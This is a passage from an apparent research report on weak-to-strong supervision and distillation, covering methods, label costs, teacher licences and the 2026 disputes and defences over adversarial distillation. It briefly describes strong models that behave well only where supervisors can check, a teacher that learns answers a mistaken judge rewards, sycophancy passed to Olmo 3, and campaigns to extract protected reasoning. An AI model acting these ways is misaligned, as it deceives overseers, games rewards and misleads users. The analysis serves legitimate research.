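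It isn't clear how much the critic contributed. Before any training, the researchers reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. Even with these, the strong model followed the instructions in at least one of 16 attempts 88.0% of the time, compared with 77.8% with no critique or revision. The chance to revise may have helped more than the advice, but the study didn't test revision without a critique. On the science questions, the same kind of critique lowered the result from 83.8% to 83.3%.

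For training, Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct. Like the filter, this check requires known correct answers. They also cite earlier work describing strong models that behaved well on prompts the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on others. The check would miss this failure wherever no correct answer is available.

### Transferring a change instead of a model

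The objection is strongest for on-policy distillation. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that this training, with a weak teacher, can at best reproduce the teacher. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, where a 7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50% when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%.

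The teacher had improved a great deal through reinforcement learning, from 28.5%, so it still had something to offer. Feng and colleagues scored each token by how much that training had changed the teacher's probability for it:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{T_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher after reinforcement learning and $\pi_{T_0}$ is the same model before it. Suppose the training raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, and the stronger student already gives it 0.50. Ordinary on-policy distillation would score the token at log(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 and lower the student's probability for it. The new score is log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10, which raises that probability. This score is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, computed from a model that has already finished training.

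The 7-billion-parameter student rose to 63.1% when trained with these scores and a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, which also started above the teacher, went from 72.5% to 77.6%.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds an artificial teacher by adding the difference between two smaller models' next-token scores to the student's original scores. This applies delta learning's idea to single tokens. With Qwen3 models of 4 and 0.6 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter student's average on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although the better of the two small models averaged only 14.9%. In the paper's main experiment, the small teacher had gone through reinforcement learning and scored 48.8%, so it was weaker than the student only in size. The student finished at 51.8%.

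That student was Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. It averaged about 24% on AIME 2024 and 2025 before training, but Jin and colleagues measured the same model at 71.7% on those tests with reasoning switched on. The student's gains therefore probably came from ability it already had, which is how Burns and colleagues expected weak supervision to work.

According to *Allspark* (2026), many recent weak-to-strong distillation methods transfer a change in this way, while others leave the strong model unchanged and use weak models to guide it as it generates text. Transferring a change avoids pulling the student down to the teacher's level, but the change can still be a bad one. In mathematics, a program checked the teacher's answers during reinforcement learning. If the teacher had instead learned to give answers that a mistaken judge rewarded, the same method would transfer that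 behavior too.

### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Reward modelling had the lowest PGR in 2023, and newer results are mixed. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the Llama student matched human preferences 73.1% of the time, 3.1 points more than its supervisor and slightly more than a copy trained on correct labels. But on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset, the gain disappeared, and the student and supervisor both scored 88.5%. Some students did worse than their supervisors even on the kind of data they were trained on. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, scored 3.1 points lower than its supervisor.

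Differences between datasets hurt the students more than the weak labels did. On an unfamiliar dataset, students averaged 6.4 points below a model trained on that dataset's own correct labels. Training the students on correct labels from the original dataset would have closed only 1.2 points of that gap. Keeping the student's activations close to the pretrained model's closed most of that 1.2-point difference, but transfer still failed for some pairs of datasets.

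These models were also much closer in size than many of the pairs in the OpenAI study, and PGR becomes unreliable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. In one case, the supervisor scored 87.97%, the student 88.79% and the ceiling 88.05%, so the PGR was over 1,000% even though the student beat the supervisor by less than one point.

### What one direction says about the other

Success with a weak supervisor shows that imperfect labels can draw out ability the student already has. A small student may not have that ability, so this success doesn't show that it can manage without a large teacher. A 13-billion-parameter model that answers 74% of questions correctly before training needs very different help from a half-billion-parameter model that can't yet solve the problem.

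Success with a strong teacher is poor evidence about weak supervision. It shows that a student can learn from good labels, but not that it would avoid learning the errors in bad ones. If a student copies a large model very faithfully, that might even be a warning, because a student that faithful would also copy a weak supervisor's mistakes.

Some findings carry over from strong-to-weak supervision. A student can still fit its labels too closely and get worse at the real task, as in teacher hacking. Random mistakes in the labels still tend to average out, while systematic ones don't. A student can also get a useful training signal from models no better than itself, as with weak teachers in pretraining and pairs of weak models in delta learning.

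### From people to a large model to a small one

A developer could combine the two directions by having people align a large model and then using that model to align small ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 models partly follow this order, since human preferences helped train the large models that taught the six small ones. Whether people are the weaker party in the first step depends on the task. They can judge whether a refusal is polite, but they often can't judge whether a long program is safe.

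An example with invented numbers shows how much the small model's accuracy depends on that step. Suppose people label yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and the large model could reach 90% with perfect labels. A PGR of 50% would bring the large model to 80%. If a small model then copies it but gives the opposite answer on a random 10% of questions, the small model will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. With a PGR of 10%, as in OpenAI's reward modelling, the large model would reach only 72% and the small one about 68%, which is worse than the human labellers. Training the small model directly on the human labels, with the same 10% of answers flipped, would give 66%, so the large model would have added very little.

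The mistakes that remain after the first step are likely to be systematic. If people favour confident answers, the large model can learn that preference and apply it to every label it gives. The small model would then be trained on a consistent pattern, without the disagreements between people that might have weakened it. Having the large model grade the small one wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would share the preference.

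Researchers have tested chains in which each model supervises a larger one. Burns and colleagues put intermediate models between a small supervisor and a large student, which helped in chess, made little difference on language tasks and didn't help reward modelling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues raised their largest student's chess score from 44.1% to 48.2% with a chain of filtered students, but only from 38.1% to 39.1% without the filter. They trained the filters using correct answers. Neither study extended the chain back down to a small model.

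An advantage of the last step is that people may still be able to check the small model long after they can no longer check the large one. They could then test the small model directly on the behaviour they care about, using prompts and judgements that didn't come from the large model.

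## What dependence on large teachers means for smaller developers

A small developer needs enough money to pay for its teacher and permission to train on the teacher's outputs. Labels are now so cheap that permission may be the harder problem. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused several Chinese firms of copying closed models on an enormous scale, and some of the companies' countermeasures also affect ordinary customers.

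### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label from a large model costs less than a tenth as much as one from a person. Their labeller read an average of 830 tokens, containing the instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries, and wrote a 61-token explanation. For the estimate they used GPT-4's prices in 2023, although the labeller in their experiments was PaLM 2. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. Judging each pair in both orders therefore cost

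$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.057$$

The estimate for human labels is based on Google Cloud's annotation rates, about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label cost about $0.67, nearly 12 times as much as an AI label.

The price of human labels leaves out the cost of training annotators, and the price of AI labels leaves out the work of setting up the labeller. The price gap is probably wider in fields such as medicine, because experts charge more than crowd workers, but developers in those fields also have more reason to doubt the large model's labels.

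A preference label from a teacher can cost more than a demonstration, as Sharma and colleagues pointed out. If a prompt has 100 tokens, each answer has 500, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, a demonstration costs as much as reading 2,600 tokens. A comparison of two answers, with 200 tokens of instructions and a 100-token explanation, costs as much as reading 1,800 tokens, or 3,600 if the teacher compares them in both orders. The two answers must also be generated, though a small student can write them cheaply.

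### A budget for 50,000 pairs

With Lee and colleagues' token counts, judging 50,000 pairs in both orders means reading 83 million tokens and writing 6.1 million. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices in dollars per million tokens read and written, the cost is

$$83\,p_{\text{in}} + 6.1\,p_{\text{out}}$$

List prices change often, so the second and third rows below use round, invented prices for a leading closed model and for an open-weight model that another company hosts. Developers can substitute current prices. The last column shows the cost if the judge reasons for 1,000 tokens before each verdict.

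| Labeller | Price per million tokens read / written | Short explanations | 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at 2023 prices | $30 / $60 | $2,856 | $8,490 |
| Leading closed model (invented price) | $5 / $25 | $568 | $2,915 |
| Hosted open-weight model (invented price) | $0.25 / $1 | $27 | $121 |
| People, one label per pair | – | $33,500 | – |

The length of the judge's reasoning can affect cost as much as the choice of model. At these prices, a closed model that writes brief explanations costs about five times as much as an open-weight model that writes long ones. Having the closed model write equally long explanations multiplies its cost by five.

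GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents a prompt. At that rate, 50,000 prompts would cost roughly $1,850. That is more than the table suggests for a leading closed model, partly because GPT-4o rated several answers to each prompt on four qualities.

Checking these labels can cost more than buying them. At Lee and colleagues' rate, having people label 1,000 of the pairs would cost $670, which is more than the table's price for the whole set of labels with short explanations from the closed model. Skipping the check to save money would be a mistake, because systematic errors in the labels don't average out. Pairing answers from two small models avoids the judge's fee, but it works only for some pairs of models.

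The price of labels of a given quality will probably keep falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, labels that cost $568 would cost about $44 a year later. But the estimate is for a fixed level of performance, so a developer who always switches to the newest leading model won't see the same fall. Benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to label quality.

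### Hosting a teacher

A developer can also run an open-weight teacher on machines it owns or rents. A model with 235 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 470 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips but not on one with four.

Suppose such a machine costs $24 an hour to rent and processes 5,000 tokens a second. (Both figures are invented, and the real speed depends on the model, the software and the share of tokens it has to write.) The 89 million tokens in the budget would take about five hours and cost $119, over four times the $27 for the same model through a hosting company, which can spread its costs over many customers. Leaving the machine running for 30 days would cost $17,280.

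Hosting the teacher for a single batch of labels is a poor way to save money. It makes more sense when the developer needs the teacher's full token probabilities, can't send its data to another company, or wants to be sure the teacher won't change during the project. Token-by-token training may also cost less than reinforcement learning. At the same $3 per chip per hour, Alibaba's on-policy distillation run would have cost $5,400 and its reinforcement learning run about $54,000.

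A small model's published training cost can leave out what its developer spent on teachers. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it excludes the cost of data that they accuse the company of taking from American models. Whether or not the accusation is true, a developer who budgets from such a figure should check what it covers.

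### What terms and licences allow

Since at least 2023, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have barred customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. These rules restrict the purpose of the training, not the technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

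A general-purpose assistant sold by a start-up clearly competes with ChatGPT or Claude. It is less clear whether a university's free research model does, or a small model that only sorts hospital letters. The developer of such a model would need the provider's written permission to be sure.

Small developers face the same problem when they ask a large model for judgements instead of answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning "to help train, reproduce, or improve another model". Preference labels are outputs, and developers train on them to improve another model. Location also limits which teachers a developer can use. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a small Chinese laboratory can't use it as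 a teacher for any purpose.

Licences for open-weight models are usually more permissive, but they differ. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed developers to use it for distillation. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which sets no conditions on outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 3, in April 2024, forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence, three months later, allowed this but required developers to begin the name of any resulting model they released with "Llama".

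The kind of access also limits which signals a developer can collect:

| Access | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its provider | Yes, but often without the full reasoning, and the terms restrict training | Yes, with the same restriction | Generally not for text the student wrote |
| Open-weight model hosted by another company | Yes, subject to the licence and the host's terms | Yes, subject to both | Depends on the host |
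| Open-weight model on the developer's own machines | Yes, subject to the licence | Yes, subject to the licence | Yes, for every possible token |

On-policy distillation depends almost entirely on open-weight teachers or a company's own models. Preference training can use open-weight or closed teachers. Open recipes such as Olmo 3 have used both, so their developers had to consider the conditions attached to each.

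Published datasets make a developer's legal position harder to judge. SmolLM3's developers got GPT-4o's judgements by reusing Tülu 3's data, without querying GPT-4o. Someone who downloads a dataset hasn't necessarily agreed to OpenAI's terms, and it is uncertain how far those terms apply to people who reuse the data. Without the lawyers a large company can consult, a small laboratory may have to decide for itself how much risk to take.

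### Accusations from February to July 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude without permission to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies wanted more than demonstrations, and that DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks in which Claude served as a reward model. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune the next day, described the accusation as part of a long-running argument over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

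Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, made a similar accusation in a White House memo in April. He described coordinated campaigns that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

By July, Congress was considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign organisations that extract capabilities from American models. Supporters argue that existing law is too weak. 虎嗅网's *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that American prosecutors have trouble using computer-fraud law against people overseas. Trade-secret law requires proof that particular outputs led to a rival model's abilities, and such proof is hard to provide.

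Reports of the bill's progress conflict. 虎嗅网 reported on 10 July that the House of Representatives had passed it, but a 29 July report from Taipei, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), mentioned only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection. The later, more specific account is probably right. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the federal government to pass it.

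### Countermeasures from September to November

The joint agency advisory, published in September, named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They recommended that American companies improve detection, share information, and subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training.

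According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September as factually and legally groundless and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique. On 18 September, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

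On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to obtain its models' protected reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it ended the campaign. The company linked a central group of these users to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence, citing security. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

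Anthropic described its defences on 12 October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Early evidence suggested that they had cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to Claude's written reasoning, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains one of the defences, a change to how developers' programs exchange messages with Claude. The program receives Claude's reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue. The system now rejects a message if the program has changed the earlier conversation. Developers can choose to have the reasoning removed instead, and Claude then continues without it.

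On 20 November, OpenAI described its own measures against adversarial distillation in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In the company's tests, attempts to obtain protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, a model from September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The Chinese news report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that OpenAI was closing thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and had asked Congress to act.

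On 22 October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported another proposal in Congress, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, help companies defend themselves against distillation attacks. One of the bill's sponsors argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

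### What hidden reasoning is worth to a student

Both companies concentrate on protecting reasoning because a student learns more from it than from a summary. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic trained students on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%.

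OpenAI ran a similar comparison with two copies of the same student model. One learned from a teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The copy trained on the exact reasoning did better on most cybersecurity tests, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports.

The student trained on summaries still solved more than 70% of the programming problems. Without its score before training, we can't tell how much the summaries taught it, but hiding the reasoning clearly doesn't make the remaining output useless. For a small developer with permission to train on a closed model's answers, 8.6 points is one estimate of how much lower its student will score without the hidden reasoning. Open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 show their reasoning, which is one reason open recipes rely on them for demonstrations.

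### The case on safeguards and security

The companies' first argument is about safety. Anthropic wrote in February that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise argues in an issue brief that copying a model's abilities without its safety measures raises the risk of misuse.

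Distillation often weakened refusals in small students, but so did training on harmless data without a teacher, and choosing better data made some students safer. The developer's own safety training therefore matters at least as much as the origin of the data. Anthropic's October statement fits this evidence better, because in it Anthropic criticizes the choices of companies that have released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

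The second argument is about national security. Anthropic believes that distillation lets Chinese companies get round American export limits on advanced chips, and that people who see rapid Chinese progress wrongly conclude that the limits have failed. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek. This shows that the Chinese military is interested in such models, but not how much of the system's ability came from American models, which is harder to establish and is what matters for a rule about distillation.

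Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the firms they accuse, so they have a commercial reason to restrict distillation. However, 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away.

### Doubts about the evidence and the definition

Outsiders can't check most of the accusations. Anthropic attributes each campaign to a particular company with high confidence and explains why in general terms, but the underlying records are private. The agencies' advisory names many models and skills but doesn't include the supporting data.

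The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek may have used those models later for updated versions, so the advisory may be wrong only about the dates. The mistake is still a reason for caution, because the advisory offers little else to check.

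The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. OpenAI published that model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may download it and train on its outputs. Listing it beside closed models blurs the difference between using an open-weight teacher and breaking a closed provider's terms. Developers of open models most need the law to preserve that difference.

Critics of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act raise the same concern. According to 何's summary, they argue that the bill defines model extraction too broadly because it relies on breaches of terms of service. These private contracts vary between companies and can change at any time, so a provider could in effect change the grounds for federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The critics would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

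The bill would also create a public list of organisations that carry out such extraction. The critics want a published summary of the evidence for each entry, so that the list doesn't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. They also ask for explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. With these changes, the law would still cover the largest alleged campaigns, but a laboratory that misread a contract would be at much less risk.

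### Effects on small laboratories

There is little public evidence that the new measures have harmed legitimate small developers. No one has counted how many researchers lost access or abandoned a project, and the companies have not published how many honest applicants they turned away. The measures do suggest where problems would appear.

In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudulent accounts often came through these routes, which academics and small companies also use. The restriction on changing earlier messages applied first to new accounts. For Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, so a new start-up has to meet requirements that an established competitor can ignore. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts.

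Anthropic acknowledges that some ordinary programs need rewriting, such as those that shorten the early part of a long conversation to save space or change the available tools partway through. Removing the reasoning is a temporary workaround for the error, but Anthropic warns that it can make Claude write many more tokens, which raises the bill. A large company can assign an engineer to the problem, but in a small laboratory it may fall to the person running the experiments.

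Filters can also make mistakes. 许 reports that Anthropic's filter for attempts to obtain reasoning wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that since 24 September the company has charged for requests blocked by filters this accurate. Judging 50,000 pairs in both orders takes 100,000 requests, so the filter would wrongly block at most about 100 if that rate applied evenly. But it may not apply evenly, because the requests in a labelling job are nearly identical. If one triggers the filter by mistake, many others may too.

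The size of a job doesn't distinguish honest developers from distillers either. Those 100,000 requests are two thirds of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic describes large volumes of repetitive requests aimed at a narrow skill as a typical sign of distillation, and an ordinary labelling job looks much like that.

A developer who gets an error message at least knows that something is wrong. The agencies' advice to alter answers subtly could do more harm in cases of mistaken identity, because a small laboratory might train a student on degraded labels without knowing it. The laboratory's only protection would be to check a sample of the labels by hand or against a second model.

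### Relying on a few teachers

The open models and experiments in this literature depend on few teachers. Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 each drew on at least one of GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek R1. A fault in one teacher can therefore spread to several students. For example, Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on the Qwen3 pairs. SmolLM3 also learned from such pairs, so its developers have good reason to test for the same problem.

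Much of this supply comes from companies that the American agencies have accused. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reported in mid-October that the US government had not responded to distillation by putting Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. Listing a company might discourage new releases, but it wouldn't by itself stop anyone from using weights they had already downloaded. Zhou also describes bans on government purchases of Chinese models. A small developer that sells to the government would need to know whether such a ban covers a student model trained on a Chinese model's answers.

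The accusations also raise the possibility that a permissively licensed teacher was trained on a closed model's outputs without permission. According to the advisory, Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, several months after it released the Qwen3 models that many of these recipes use. Developers have no practical way to check whether newer teachers were trained this way. The licence covers only what the teacher's owner allows, so it doesn't show whether another company objects to how the owner trained the model.

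Developers who depend on a closed teacher can lose access to it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code that many academic papers had used. After researchers objected, OpenAI kept access open for them. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so two laboratories may get different labels from what looks like the same teacher.

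If a teacher model is withdrawn, earlier work that relied on it is still useful as long as the researchers published their data. Anyone can retrain a student on Tülu 3's stored labels, even if GPT-4o is no longer available. But without GPT-4o, nobody could use the same judge on new prompts or get the fresh labels that help prevent over-optimisation. Undisclosed model details limit reproduction even while a model is available. Without parameter counts for the PaLM 2 models, other researchers can't reproduce the ratio of labeller size to student size that Lee and colleagues tested.

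The effect of replacing a teacher depends on the kind of training signal it provides. Using a newer judge and newer models to generate the answers hardly changed Olmo 3's average score, but switching teachers between imitation and on-policy distillation lowered scores in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The hardest teacher to replace is therefore usually one whose weights the developer can keep.

A developer using a closed teacher can save every prompt, answer and label, along with the model's exact version, the date and the terms that applied. A fixed set of pairs labelled by people also helps if the teacher changes or disappears. The developer can run a possible replacement on those pairs and see how its judgements differ before using them to train another student.
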